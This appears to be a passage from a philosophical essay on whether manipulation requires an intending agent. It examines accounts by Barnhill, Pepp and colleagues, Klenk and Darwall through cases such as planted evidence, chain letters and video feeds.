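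She then narrows Noggle's idea. In one example, a father secretly gives his daughter ecstasy so that she will agree to cancel a trip. He makes her fall short of ideals for deliberation, but Barnhill doesn't think he manipulates her, because a drug doesn't influence beliefs, desires or emotions directly. In another, an adviser wins over a president by sincerely pointing out that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected. The president becomes more selfish than he ought to be, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has only given him information and advice. She concludes that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals in ways that typically go against their self-interest, or probably do in the situation at hand.

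In the draft, the influence must also be intentional, and the relevant ideals are the manipulator's own. Barnhill's 2014 definition drops both requirements. It defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of ideals for them, in ways that are typically not in her self-interest or are likely not to be in the present context. Her example of a guilt trip changed accordingly. In both versions, a father makes his daughter feel so guilty about worrying her parents that she cancels a trip. In the draft, his behaviour is manipulative only if he regards her guilt as excessive. In the 2014 version, which Klenk quotes, he thinks extreme guilt is appropriate, but Barnhill still counts his behaviour as manipulation.

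Harrison reports that Barnhill leaves open whether manipulation can be unintentional, writing that the answer "depends upon who you ask". But the wording of Barnhill's 2014 definition doesn't require an intention, so it is a natural starting point for anyone who wants to define manipulation without one.

### A streak of mud and a stranger

Pepp and colleagues use two cases to show the problem with stopping there. In one, Jane mistakes a streak of mud for a crack. In the other, Daniel has been sober for three months and recently left a destructive relationship in which he and his partner drank too much together. He sees a stranger who looks very much like his former partner and suddenly longs to get drunk and relive the early excitement of the relationship.

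Both cases seem to fit Barnhill's definition. The mud gives Jane a false belief, and false beliefs about one's surroundings are typically not in one's interest. The stranger gives Daniel a desire that conflicts with what he thinks he should do and could ruin his health. Yet the mud hasn't manipulated Jane, and the stranger, who may not have noticed Daniel, hasn't manipulated him. The definition therefore overgenerates, meaning that it counts cases as manipulation that plainly are not. The Cardiff post gives this as the reason relatively few philosophers have pursued an account of manipulation that doesn't require intentions.

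Barnhill might exclude the cases by appealing to the word "directly", which Harrison glasses as "by saying or doing something", since mud does neither. But on this reading the definition requires somebody to speak or act, so it no longer supports Wood's claim about institutions. The reading also doesn't clearly exclude Daniel's case, since the stranger may be doing something, such as walking past his table. In the draft, "directly" instead describes how the influence reaches the mind, which distinguishes the smell of baking from the drug. The sight of the mud reaches Jane as directly as the smell reaches the buyers, so this sense doesn't exclude her case.

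One could also accept that the mud manipulates Jane and the stranger's appearance manipulates Daniel. Wood's approach makes this less strange than it sounds. If Daniel relapses, he may lose as much as if a drinks company had hired the stranger to sit there. Someone who cares mainly about protecting people in Daniel's position has some reason to call both cases manipulation, as a doctor treats a broken leg the same way whether the patient fell or somebody pushed him.

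But accepting this would mean counting mirages, misheard names and songs that bring back an old love affair as manipulation, and the word would then mean little more than "bad influence on the mind". The wider use also wouldn't settle the original problem. People who complain that a video feed manipulates them are claiming that it differs from a streak of mud, and we would still have to address that claim even if we called both manipulation. We would need a new word for the difference and would then have to define it.

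### Why the feature is there

Pepp and colleagues try to capture the difference by adding a second requirement. On their view, a feature or piece of behaviour counts as manipulation only if it tends to influence other people's behaviour in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if part of the reason the source has it is that it tends to have "this kind of influence". The second requirement is the explanatory condition, and the explanation need not involve anyone's intentions.

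The condition excludes Jane's mud. Perhaps a passing cyclist left it there, in which case its resemblance to a crack does not help to explain its presence. If a prankster had smeared an identical streak there to make pedestrians jump, that streak would meet the condition, because its tendency to fool people would help to explain why it was there.

Daniel's stranger also fails the condition, since Daniel's likely reaction doesn't explain the stranger's looks. But if the stranger dressed to be attractive, a tendency to arouse desire without much reflection does partly explain the stranger's appearance. A defender of the condition can reply that this isn't "this kind of influence", because the clothes are there to attract people, whereas Daniel reacts to a resemblance. This seems correct, but the verdict then depends on how narrowly one describes the influence, and the condition doesn't specify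 how narrow the description should be.

Manne's Joan, who gives neglectful relatives lavish presents that make them feel guilty, meets the condition if their guilt is part of what keeps her giving. It doesn't matter whether this amounts to an unconscious intention, a habit or something else.

An advertising jingle easily meets this condition. The company broadcasts the tune because it sticks in people's heads and makes them reach for the product without thinking. Baron would reach the same verdict based on the company's aims. The two approaches give different answers if the composer wrote the tune simply because she liked it, and an automatic system kept playing it because sales rose whenever it played. The tune is then still on the air because of its effect on listeners, even though nobody chose it for that reason.

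An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. Two video feeds each choose from 1,000 clips, and the average clip would hold a certain viewer for 3 minutes. One clip has a predicted watch time of 12 minutes. The first feed picks clips at random and happens to pick that one. The second feed picks it because its predicted watch time is the highest. The viewer sees the same clip either way and watches it for 12 minutes.

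Suppose the prediction for that clip had been 3 minutes. The random feed would still have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing it, but the second feed would have shown something else. So the clip's ability to keep the viewer watching helps explain why the second feed showed it, but not why the random feed did.

This doesn't yet show that the second feed meets the condition, because people can watch something for 12 minutes for good reasons. Suppose the viewer, on reflection, would have chosen to watch for 2 minutes, and a series of cliffhangers keeps her there for the other 10. Without the cliffhangers, the feed would have predicted 2 minutes, which is below average, and would not have picked the clip. So the clip's tendency to keep her watching longer than she would choose helps explain why she sees it. If the clip had instead taught her to repair her boiler, and she would have chosen to watch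 all of it, the feed would still have picked it, because the predicted watch time would have been the same. But the clip would not have bypassed her decision-making, so it would not have been manipulation.

In this example, a viewer who gets the clip with the cliffhangers loses 10 minutes on either feed, but the history condition has the awkward consequence that only the second feed can have manipulated her. The agency condition had a similar result for the two surgeons who cite the same survival rate with different aims. Replacing intention with history lets more sources count as manipulators, but on this view manipulation still depends on something that may make no difference to the target's experience.

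### An orchid, an infant and a chain letter

Some orchids have flowers that resemble female bees. Male bees try to mate with the flowers and carry pollen from one to the next. The resemblance evolved because orchids that fooled more bees left more offspring. This looks like a clear case of an influence that persists because of its effect, although nobody wanted it to.

Biologists have used the word "manipulation" for much the same thing. In a 1978 paper on animal signals, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed treating signals as ways for one animal to change another's behaviour to its own advantage, rather than as ways of sharing information. On their view, something is a signal because natural selection favoured it for this effect, so no animal needs to intend anything. Their idea closely resembles the explanatory condition and shows that one can explain an influence by its effects without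 bringing in a mind. But their technical use of the word covers signals that benefit both animals as well as those that exploit the receiver, so we cannot infer from it what people mean when they accuse each other of manipulation.

Pepp and colleagues don't have to say that the orchid manipulates the bee, because their first requirement mentions rational decision-making, and a male bee may have none to bypass. They can't give that reply when the target is human. Adults find a newborn's cry very hard to ignore, plausibly because babies with such cries were more likely to survive. The cry is the way it is because of its effect on adults, yet few people would say that a newborn manipulates her parents.

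The first requirement often explains why a baby's cry is not manipulation. When she is hungry, her parents learn this from the cry and feed her, which is what they have most reason to do. But if she is fed, dry and healthy and still crying, her exhausted father might order an expensive gadget that he knows to be useless. The cry would then have led him to act against his better judgement, and babies cry as they do partly because crying moves adults to act, so both requirements seem to be met.

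This doesn't refute Pepp and colleagues, because they offer the explanatory condition as necessary for manipulation, not sufficient. But that also means a feed's meeting the condition doesn't show that it manipulates its viewers. They would need a further requirement that excludes the infant and includes the feed. Requiring the source to have an aim would exclude a newborn, but that is the requirement they are trying to avoid.

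A chain letter is a better example for opponents of the agency condition. Imagine a letter that promises good luck to those who copy it and pass it on. Somebody misreads a line while copying, and the new version threatens bad luck to those who don't. Frightened readers copy this version more often, until it is the only one left. Nobody added the threat to scare people, and each sender just wants to be rid of the letter. But the threat survives because it frightens readers into copying it, and it seems natural to call the letter manipulative. Opponents needed an influence that persists because it works on people, although nobody wanted it to, and the letter seems to be one.

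The letter also suggests which part of Wood's claim is worth keeping. Firms may find slogans by luck, and those whose slogans don't sell go bankrupt. The remaining advertising exists partly because of how it affects people, whether or not anyone at the surviving firms understands why it works. A price rise after a frost is different because it gives shoppers a genuine reason to buy less and doesn't bypass their reasoning.

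The most serious difficulty concerns tricks that rest on a false theory of what moves people. One-off tricks are not a problem in themselves. Iago had never used the handkerchief before, but he knew that such things inflame jealous husbands, so their tendency to do so helps explain why he planted it. A swindler, by contrast, might have an astrology book that advises him to flatter people born in March, advice its author drew from a shuffled pack of cards. He has never flattered anyone before, but he tries it on a woman with a March birthday. Like many people, she is vain, and she hands over her savings.

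The swindler has surely manipulated her. Flattery tends to get past people's judgement, but he flattered her because of the cards and his faith in the book, not because of that tendency. The case therefore counts against a necessary condition, because it is manipulation that fails to meet it. The natural fix is to let a source qualify if the feature is there either because it tends to influence people or because somebody believes that it will. The revised condition still allows manipulation without a manipulator. But it no longer replaces intention with a single idea, and one may wonder why such different histories should both produce manipulation.

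### Purpose without a mind

Klenk's own definition, in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), covers the swindler more easily. It says that manipulation is influence that is aimed at a goal and whose means are not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target. Klenk calls this the indifference view. The swindler wants the woman's money and doesn't choose flattery to show her a reason to part with it. On this view he manipulates her, whatever his reason for expecting flattery to work.

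The view grew out of cases involving people. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, adapts an example from Moti Gorin about a politician who discovers that voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and they elect her, though she doesn't care about it herself. The voters believe something true for good reasons, so she hasn't led them to fall short of any ideal. Klenk still thinks she manipulates them, because she would have used whatever worked. On his account, she violates a norm about the intentions with which people may influence one another, and violating that norm is necessary and sufficient for manipulation.

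A norm about intentions cannot apply to something that has none. The 2024 version extends the account to such things by treating purpose as function. When Klenk shouts "Hold the door!", his aim of getting someone to hold it explains the shout. When a website makes it hard to cancel a subscription, the function of keeping subscribers explains the design. A recommender system may likewise have the function of keeping people watching. Klenk holds that a design can have such a function even if no person, group or machine intended the result. A person's aim or a design's function can therefore make influence purposeful rather than accidental, even if the purpose of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means.

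*Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* points out that a web page can acquire a function its designer never intended if software tests several versions and adopts whichever brings in the most traffic. Klenk's functions and the explanatory condition overlap in such cases, and both exclude Jane's mud, which isn't there for the sake of any effect on people.

They differ over what the influence does to the target. Klenk doesn't require it to bypass anyone's reasoning. In the numerical example, the second feed would manipulate the viewer even when it shows her how to repair her boiler, because it picks the clip for its 12 minutes and not for any reason she has to watch it. Klenk would presumably compare the feed to the politician, who also gives people something good for the wrong reason. But much of what seems wrong with the politician is that she pretends to care. The feed isn't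 insincere, so the comparison is much less convincing.

Klenk's definition also includes too much, because it has no requirement about the target's reasoning. An alarm clock has the function of waking its owner, and its maker chose the most effective noise for that, not one that would show the owner reasons to get up. By the definition, the clock manipulates its owner. The clock may also meet the explanatory condition, but that condition isn't meant to be sufficient. The definition is too broad for human influence as well. Barnhill's baker puts the cookies in the window because the smell brings customers in, and someone who hugs a grieving friend usually does it to comfort him, not to reveal a reason for feeling better.

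Klenk could say that the smell does reveal a reason to buy the cookies, and that the hug reveals to the friend that somebody cares. But the definition depends on why the influencer chose these means, and the baker may have thought only about sales. Klenk calls it "a key challenge" for the account to avoid classifying too many AI systems as manipulative. He suggests comparing the means the influencer chose with those someone would have chosen to reveal reasons. By this test the baker might not be manipulative, since the cookies would smell the same either way. But the politician would not be manipulative either, since someone who wanted to reveal reasons would have given the voters the same good arguments. The definition does count the politician as manipulative, and that example helped motivate the account.

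The problem is hard to fix because indifference is a fault in the politician, who ought to care whether she is giving voters reasons, but not in an alarm clock. If Klenk restricts manipulation to sources that ought to care, he excludes the clock but probably also the recommender system, and he comes close to the stronger version of the agency condition. If he counts any absence of concern, he can include the recommender system but must also include the clock. Baron faced the same choice with the phrase "insufficient concern".

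### Loose talk or a new concept

Pepp and colleagues don't rely only on the explanatory condition. They also consider what to say if no definition that leaves out intentions captures what people mean by "manipulation".

One option is to treat descriptions of machines as manipulative as loose but useful talk. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether a feed literally manipulates anyone, as long as the description helps people make sense of their dealings with it. People who know that the earth turns still say that the sun rises, and they plan their mornings accordingly. In the same way, someone who thinks of a feed as a manipulator may watch more warily and look for the tricks that keep her there, which would be useful even if the description were false.

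This option concedes the literal question to defenders of the agency condition. Anyone who falls back on loose talk has to give up the Cardiff post's claim that the charge against algorithms "isn't metaphorical or imprecise talk at all". The explanatory condition would no longer define manipulation, but only specify when the comparison with a manipulator is apt. The concession also matters in law. If a company's feed manipulates only in a loose sense, the company could argue that a law against manipulation doesn't cover the feed, and it would have a point unless the law defined the word more broadly.

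The other option, which the authors tentatively prefer, is to revise the concept. Philosophers call this an ameliorative approach, in which we start from what we need a concept for and look for the definition that would serve that purpose best. There are precedents in law, such as indirect discrimination. An employer whose height requirement excludes most women can be guilty of it even if he never meant to exclude them. Extending "discrimination" to such cases drew attention to harms that people had tended to overlook because nobody intended them. A concept of manipulation built around the explanatory condition could likewise draw attention to designs that survive because they get past people's judgement.

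Current usage may be loose enough to make such a revision easier. In the draft, Barnhill discusses Felicia Ackerman's suspicion that manipulation cannot be defined, because many conditions bear on whether the word applies and no particular combination settles it. Ackerman's list includes shrewdness and ulterior motives, which only something with a mind could have, but also playing on nonrational impulses and inhibiting rational deliberation, which a feed could do without a mind. Barnhill finds the suggestion tempting. If Ackerman is right, revising the concept would mean giving some of these conditions more weight, and would not require abandoning a settled meaning.

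The revision has drawbacks too. Proposing it means conceding that "manipulation", as people now use the word, may well require an intention, so the proposal cannot show that Baron is wrong about the present concept. It also makes the answer depend on what the concept is for. A concept meant to protect people from harmful designs should cover sources without intentions, but there is good reason to exclude them from a concept meant to pick out whom to blame. Discrimination law handles this by keeping two categories, direct and indirect. A legislature could do the same for manipulation, but someone who has always held that only people manipulate could accept such a law without changing her mind.

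## Must the target take the source for an agent?

Readers frightened by a chain letter usually suppose that somebody wrote it to warn them. If the attribution condition is true, the letter manipulates them only because they suppose this. People watching a video feed may never ask whether anyone chose the next clip. If they don't, the condition implies that the feed can't manipulate them, regardless of how it came to work as it does. Still, one can make a fairly strong case for the condition from work on related subjects.

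### Counterfeit address

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, compares two ways of getting someone to take his foot off yours. You could let him see that you are in pain, so that he feels sorry for you, or you could demand that he move. Your pain is a reason for anyone who can relieve it, and he might notice it from a grimace that you didn't direct at anybody. The demand gives him a reason only if he accepts your authority to make it, and then he must also accept that you may complain if he doesn't move. Darwall calls the demand's reason second-personal because it exists only between people who can make claims on each other and answer to each other.

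*Morality from the second-person standpoint* (Darwall, 2006) extends the idea to requests, entreaties and reproaches. Someone who addresses another person in these ways assumes that she has the standing to do so, and calls on him to recognize it. A sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups tries to direct his will through his own acceptance of her authority. If she had no authority and only threatened to lock him up, he might still do the push-ups, but for a different kind of reason.

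A manipulator can exploit this. In Noggle's 1996 paper, a swindler poses as a policeman. He has no authority, but his victim believes an officer is addressing her. Forged banknotes work only on people who take them for money, and counterfeit address should likewise work only on people who think someone is addressing them. Nobody can think that without taking the source for an agent. So if manipulation is counterfeit address, the attribution condition follows.

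But people often manipulate without counterfeiting address. Darwall is writing about obligation and law, but his example suggests another way to manipulate. Suppose your foot doesn't hurt and you whimper only to make the man move. You have probably manipulated him, but by faking a symptom rather than a demand. He has to believe that you can feel pain, but he need not believe that you have any intentions towards him.

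Iago doesn't fit the argument well either. He makes no demands on Othello and offers what seems to be reluctant advice. For Darwall, holding someone to a demand assumes that she could see the reason for it herself. Advice doesn't require this, since you can tell someone to trust you that she should take her medicine. The argument covers Iago only if address includes any remark meant to inform or advise. It then covers most manipulation by talk, but it gives no reason to think that all manipulation involves talk.

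### Reading the manipulator's intentions

Belohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Iago hides his hatred behind a show of loyalty, which would not deceive someone who saw no intentions in him. Patricia Greenspan gives a milder example from *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. Tom has to whitewash a fence and pretends to enjoy it, until his friends pay him to let them do it. They want the job because they think Tom likes it, which they would not think of a machine painting the fence.

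Belohrad doesn't adopt the attribution condition, even though anyone who is wrong about a source's intentions must have attributed some to it. He explains that he is analysing the attempt to manipulate, whether or not it succeeds, and he compares it to lying. A statement that the speaker knows to be false is still a lie if nobody believes it. Similarly, his account requires manipulators to project an intention they don't have but requires nothing of their targets.

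One could make this a condition on successful manipulation by adding that the target must believe in the projected intention. But "taking the source for an agent" would then need clarifying, as Noggle's example of Skinner shows. Skinner's students trained him to lecture from the hallway. He took them for people, and their attention may have pleased him because he read it as interest, but he had no idea that they were doing anything to him.

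On a lenient reading of the attribution condition, the target only has to take the source for an agent of some kind. On a strict reading, he has to see the influence itself as something an agent is doing to him. Skinner met the lenient condition but not the strict one. Manipulators who disguise their intentions are often trying to hide that they are influencing anyone, so deception about intentions supports at most the lenient reading.

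Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, gives examples that also test the lenient reading. A lobbying group prints its marketing to look like a utility bill, and the person who opens it takes it for a message, though from the wrong sender. Callers falsely tell minority voters that their polling places have closed, which works on voters who think somebody is informing them. But a committee that redraws an electoral map to confine the opposition's supporters to fewer districts doesn't need those voters to have any view of the committee. Whitfield distinguishes manipulating individuals from manipulating institutions, so he could say that the committee manipulates the election and not the voters, in which case the map is no counterexample.

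### Guilt and sulking

In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson called feelings such as resentment and gratitude "reactive attitudes". They respond to the good or ill will other people show us. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent him in the same way.

Sulking and guilt trips depend on our reading attitudes into other people's behaviour. In Noggle's example, Hansel's sulking presses Gretel to choose a different restaurant because she thinks he is displeased with her. If she thought he had gone quiet because of a toothache, she might feel sorry for him, but she would feel no pressure from his silence to change her choice.

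Darwall's account explains why guilt in particular involves other minds. He holds that to feel guilty is to feel that others rightly blame you, and that people express guilt by apologizing and making amends, which acknowledges someone's authority to hold them responsible. When the father in Barnhill's example makes his daughter Janice feel guilty about her trip, she accepts that her parents have a claim on her, and she would hardly accept such a claim from a parrot that had learned the same words.

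This is good evidence that some tactics work only if the target attributes a mind to someone. But that someone need not be the source of the influence. Suppose a man wants his sister to visit their mother more often. He leaves a photograph of their mother, alone at a table laid for four, where his sister will find it. She feels guilty towards her mother and books a train. She doesn't know that her brother left the photograph, and she doesn't take the photograph itself for an agent. The guilt trip depends on her attributing hopes and disappointments to her mother, who isn't the source of the influence.

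### Influence that nobody notices

The opposing case starts from the idea that manipulation works best when the target doesn't notice anyone influencing her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. Influence is covert, in their sense, if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. They think covertness matters because someone who knows that another person is influencing her can take that into account.

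Their definition requires a source with intentions, but the target need not notice any source. They consider it plausible that a cafeteria manager manipulates diners by putting healthier food at eye level, because she relies on a bias and tries to influence them without their noticing. They don't say the same of nutrition labels, which help people to reflect. They allow that the food display's benefits might justify it even if it is manipulative.

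According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Strudler thinks it is sufficient for manipulation that someone changes a person's behaviour by a route that works only because she doesn't know about it. Suppose a restaurant owner plays slow music because it makes diners linger and order more wine, and a diner who knew this would ask for the bill. If Strudler is right, the owner manipulates her, even though she thinks of the music only as music. One such case is enough to refute the strict reading of the attribution condition.

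But a defender of the condition can reject both definitions. Strudler's awkwardly implies that friends who lure someone home for a surprise party manipulate her, since their plan depends on her ignorance at every step. It also isn't enough to point out that people often fail to notice what influences them. Klenk mentions a nurse assisting at an operation, who affects the patient without his noticing but doesn't manipulate him. An argument against the condition needs an example that nearly everyone already counts as manipulation.

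### Planted evidence

Iago manipulates Othello with a handkerchief that Othello takes for evidence and not for a message. The philosopher Paul Grice used almost the same case to explain the difference in his 1957 paper *Meaning*. If I leave a man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect him, I may succeed, but I haven't told the detective anything. Telling him something works partly because he recognizes that I want him to believe it, whereas leaving the handkerchief works only if he doesn't recognize what I'm doing.

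Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose Othello first puts the odds at 20 to 1 that Desdemona is faithful. He gives Cassio a 1 in 5 chance of having her handkerchief if she is his lover, and a 1 in 500 chance if she isn't, since he would then have to have come across it by luck. The handkerchief is therefore 100 times as likely to be in Cassio's lodgings if she is unfaithful. Finding it there moves the odds to 5 to 1 that she is unfaithful, a probability of about 83%.

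Now suppose Othello knows that Iago planted the handkerchief. Iago would have done so whether or not she was faithful, so the handkerchief is equally likely to be there in either case. The odds stay at 20 to 1 in her favour, and the probability that she is unfaithful is still about 5%. The strict reading of the attribution condition therefore requires the target to recognise an agent behind the influence, but with planted evidence that recognition destroys the influence.

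The lenient reading may survive this example, because Othello does take Iago for a person. Iago tells him that he saw Cassio wipe his beard with the handkerchief. To test the lenient reading, we can make Iago a stranger who never meets Othello and only leaves things for him to find, such as the handkerchief, one of Cassio's gloves and a half-burnt letter. Othello comes to the same conclusion and kills Desdemona. It would be very odd to say that the stranger hadn't manipulated him.

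Othello still reads intentions into what he finds, though he attributes them to Desdemona and Cassio. With other planted evidence, the target sees no intentions at all. Swindlers have salted worthless mines, scattering gold dust in them before a sale. A buyer who distrusts the seller might sneak back at night to take his own samples. He would believe what he found because he took it for plain geology.

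One might reply that salting a mine is deception rather than manipulation. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, distinguishes the two by how the target comes to hold a false belief. One could draw such a line by saying that deceivers supply misleading evidence, from which the victim may reason well, whereas manipulators interfere with the reasoning itself. The mine buyer then counts as deceived, and so perhaps does the Othello who never meets Iago. The Othello of the play is harder to classify, because Iago first makes him jealous and expects a jealous man to take "trifles light as air", as he puts it, for strong proof.

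Susser and colleagues instead treat deception as one kind of manipulation, since planting a false belief is one way to influence someone covertly. But even if they are wrong, that does little to support the attribution condition. If manipulation consists of interfering with people's reasoning, the relevant cases are the slow music and the eye-level salad. Neither gives anyone misleading evidence or depends on the target noticing an agent.

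Another reply is that Iago manipulates Othello's surroundings and not Othello. Claudia Mills, for example, prefers to keep the word "manipulation" for influences that alter the inner features of a person's choice, not the outer ones. But Othello has the same options before and after he learns where the handkerchief is. Only his beliefs and feelings about them have changed. Emotional blackmail, by contrast, does change a person's options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if a friend threatens to end the friendship unless you do as he wishes, you can no longer refuse and stay friends. A rule that excluded changes to people's circumstances would therefore exclude emotional blackmail, one of the best examples in favour of attribution, but not the handkerchief case.

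### Manipulation in full view

The covert view also has counterexamples, because nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss. Klenk adds a case from Moti Gorin, in which Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, without hiding what he wants. She relapses, her work suffers, and she loses the promotion.

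Klenk also retells a wartime case from Krstić and Saville. Japanese propagandists promise good treatment to African American soldiers who defect. Those soldiers know it is a trick, and the propagandists know that they know. But white soldiers can't be sure that the African American soldiers see through it, so distrust spreads and the army withdraws the African American units. Everyone knows who is behind the propaganda.

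Susser and colleagues reply that people who tempt or guilt someone openly have usually tried to do it secretly and failed. Strictly speaking, they say, a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware of what the manipulator is doing. This seems wrong about nagging. A teenager who gets a new phone by asking forty times has succeeded, and he never tried to hide his strategy. Whitfield's requirement that the manipulator be able to deny his intentions doesn't help much either, since nagging still works when the nagger admits what he wants.

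Manipulation therefore doesn't have to be hidden. These cases don't establish the attribution condition, though its defenders may be encouraged that in all of them the target knows a person is behind the influence. The cases show only that some manipulation is open, whereas the condition is a claim about all manipulation. To defend it, one would have to show that slow music, eye-level salad and planted handkerchiefs are never manipulative, and cases like nagging don't help to show that.

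One of Klenk's objections to the covert view also counts against the attribution condition. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking him to imagine his colleagues' faces when they see the car. If manipulation must be hidden, the salesman does not manipulate a buyer who sees through this. Klenk thinks that whether the salesman manipulates should depend on what he does, not on how alert the buyer is. The attribution condition also makes it depend on the buyer, with a stranger result. On the strict reading, a buyer not perceptive enough to notice that anyone was trying to influence him could not be manipulated, and becoming more perceptive would make him vulnerable.

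The objection is somewhat weaker if we apply both views only to successful manipulation, which does depend on how the target responds. Even so, it would be surprising if being oblivious protected people from being manipulated.

### Irving's ten tactics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation opens with ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya when she plans to do Y and he wants her to do X. Tonya presumably knows throughout that Irving is a person, but a tactic may not depend on her knowing it. To test whether it does, we can ask whether Irving could influence her in the same way through something she took to be mindless, such as an unsigned leaflet or an object he had left lying about. The table sorts the tactics by what she must attribute to the source for them to work.

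| Tactic | What Tonya must credit | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Charming her into wanting to please him | Agency | She can please only something that has wishes |
| Exaggerating the case for X or against Y | Credibility | An unsigned leaflet could mislead her in the same way |
| Making her feel guilty for preferring Y | Agency | She must think she is letting someone down, though perhaps not the source |
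| Inducing an emotion that makes X seem more fitting than it is | Neither | Music could do it |
| Convincing her that Y will cost her her friends' approval | Credibility | She must believe the prediction, whoever or whatever it comes from |
| Making her feel bad about herself and presenting X as the remedy | Credibility | An unflattering mirror could do it if she trusted the mirror |
| Nagging her | Neither | Repetition can wear her down if she expects it to stop when she gives in |
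| Making her doubt her judgement so that she relies on his advice | Credibility | Misplaced keys could cause the doubt, but she must trust the advice |
| Threatening to sulk or end the friendship | Agency and credibility | She must think that he is able to sulk and that he means it |
| Heightening her fear of some aspect of Y | Neither | A photograph could keep her mind on it |

Three of the ten tactics depend on the target taking the source for an agent, though some of these classifications are disputable. The encyclopedia calls the tactic involving Tonya's friends "peer pressure", and if the friends themselves apply the pressure, she has to take them for agents. Advice normally comes from an adviser, so relying on Irving's advice may involve taking him for one. And perhaps a person who nags wears us down in a way that a dripping tap couldn't, because we can tell that he won't accept a refusal.

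If we concede all three points, six tactics require the target to take the source for an agent. Exaggeration, induced emotion, damaged self-esteem and heightened fear still do not. Removing these four from the list would save the attribution condition, but the list would no longer describe what people ordinarily call manipulation.

A defender could grant that an unsigned leaflet might influence Tonya in the same way but deny that this would be manipulation. But if Irving wrote the leaflet to mislead her, it is hard to see how leaving his name off could make him less of a manipulator.

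### A warning from the sky

Taking a source for an agent isn't enough for manipulation either. According to a well-known story, lightning struck close to the young Martin Luther during a storm in 1505, and in his terror he vowed to become a monk. He took the storm for a call from heaven, so he believed its source had a mind, authority over him and something important to tell him, and he changed his life as a result. But if it was an ordinary storm, nothing manipulated him.

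Luther's father reportedly wondered whether the episode had been a trick of the devil. If it had been, the devil would have manipulated Luther, even though Luther's beliefs about the storm would have been the same. The explanatory condition accounts for the difference. A prior who faked thunder to recruit novices would be making the noise because it frightens people into vows, whereas real thunder isn't loud for that reason. By the same reasoning, a chatbot doesn't manipulate a lonely user merely because she takes it for a friend.

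### Would the target resent it?

Under a weaker version of the attribution condition, an influence is manipulation only if the target would resent it on learning where it came from. The target need not attribute it to anything at the time. This test gets many cases right. Othello resents Iago once he learns what Iago did, and he would presumably resent the unseen stranger too. Luther might have felt foolish on learning about electricity, but he could hardly have resented the weather. Susser and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that people who discover they have been manipulated "feel played".

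The test works in these cases because of what resentment is. Darwall draws here on the eighteenth-century philosophers Thomas Reid and Adam Smith. Reid held that people resent injuries, which Darwall distinguishes from mere harms because an injury falls short of what we have the authority to expect from others. According to Smith, a resentful person wants less to make the offender suffer than to make him see that his victim didn't deserve such treatment. Neither a storm nor a chain letter can be made to see that.

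So when the source turns out to have no mind, the test implies that there was no manipulation, but only because resentment would be out of place. This gives someone who thinks a chain letter can manipulate its readers no reason to change her mind, because using the test in all cases already assumes the agency condition.

When the source is human, people can also resent influence that isn't manipulative, or be manipulated without resenting it. Suppose an unsigned letter changes a man's vote with good arguments, and he then learns that it came from a neighbour he can't stand. He may resent having listened, but nobody manipulated him. Tom Sawyer did manipulate his friends, yet they might simply laugh on learning the truth. Tonya might even thank Irving for playing on her feelings to keep her away from an abusive partner.

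Manipulation also doesn't seem to require that the target would be justified in feeling resentment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the story in which Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb, and Irving is an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. Many people would say that she has no legitimate complaint against him, even though he has manipulated her.

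Children raise a similar problem. A father who buys sweets to stop his four-year-old howling knows the pressure comes from her, but he may think it silly to resent her for it. Strawson held that we often suspend resentment towards young children and people with serious mental disorders because we don't regard them as fully responsible. The girl's age may excuse her, but that doesn't settle whether she was manipulating her father. Whether resentment is justified depends on excuses and on what the target deserves, so justified resentment is a better guide to blame than to manipulation.

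The target's view of the source can still affect how seriously wrong the manipulation is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Greenspan holds that manipulation, when it is immoral, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. This helps to explain why manipulation by a friend can feel much worse than manipulation by a stranger. In the play, Iago manipulates Othello and betrays his trust. The stranger who leaves the handkerchief for Othello to find also manipulates him, but has no trust to betray.

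## Must the target find the source credible?

A hiker can rely on a compass without thinking it is an agent, and a juror can disbelieve everything a witness says while being sure that the witness is an agent. So the credibility condition could be true even if the attribution condition is false. The stranger who leaves a handkerchief for Othello to find is not a counterexample to the credibility condition, because Othello gives the handkerchief plenty of weight.

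However, a target can give weight to a source either by relying on it as an instrument, as the hiker does, or by trusting it as a speaker, as a juror does when believing a witness. Both meet the condition, and a manipulator can exploit both, but in different ways.

### Speakers and instruments

Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. Peter Graham explains the idea with an example in his review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. If you see your friend get up from the sofa to fetch another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If she tells you there is, she also takes responsibility for the truth of what you come to believe, and you may complain to her if there is none. Moran calls this an assurance and holds that it is a different kind of reason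 from evidence.

In *Assurance views of testimony*, Nickel describes a practical difference between relying on a person's word and relying on an instrument. If somebody challenges a belief you hold on a friend's word, you can send the challenger to the friend, but a hiker can't send a challenger to his compass. Nickel also imagines a machine that reads beliefs from brain waves. Henrik, who recently had food poisoning, wants to know whether some leftovers are safe, and the machine tells him that Serena thinks they are. That doesn't settle the matter, because her standards may be laxer than his. If Serena tells him herself, she can take his worries into account. A manipulator can also fake this attention to the listener's needs, as when a salesman recommends a mattress "for someone with your back".

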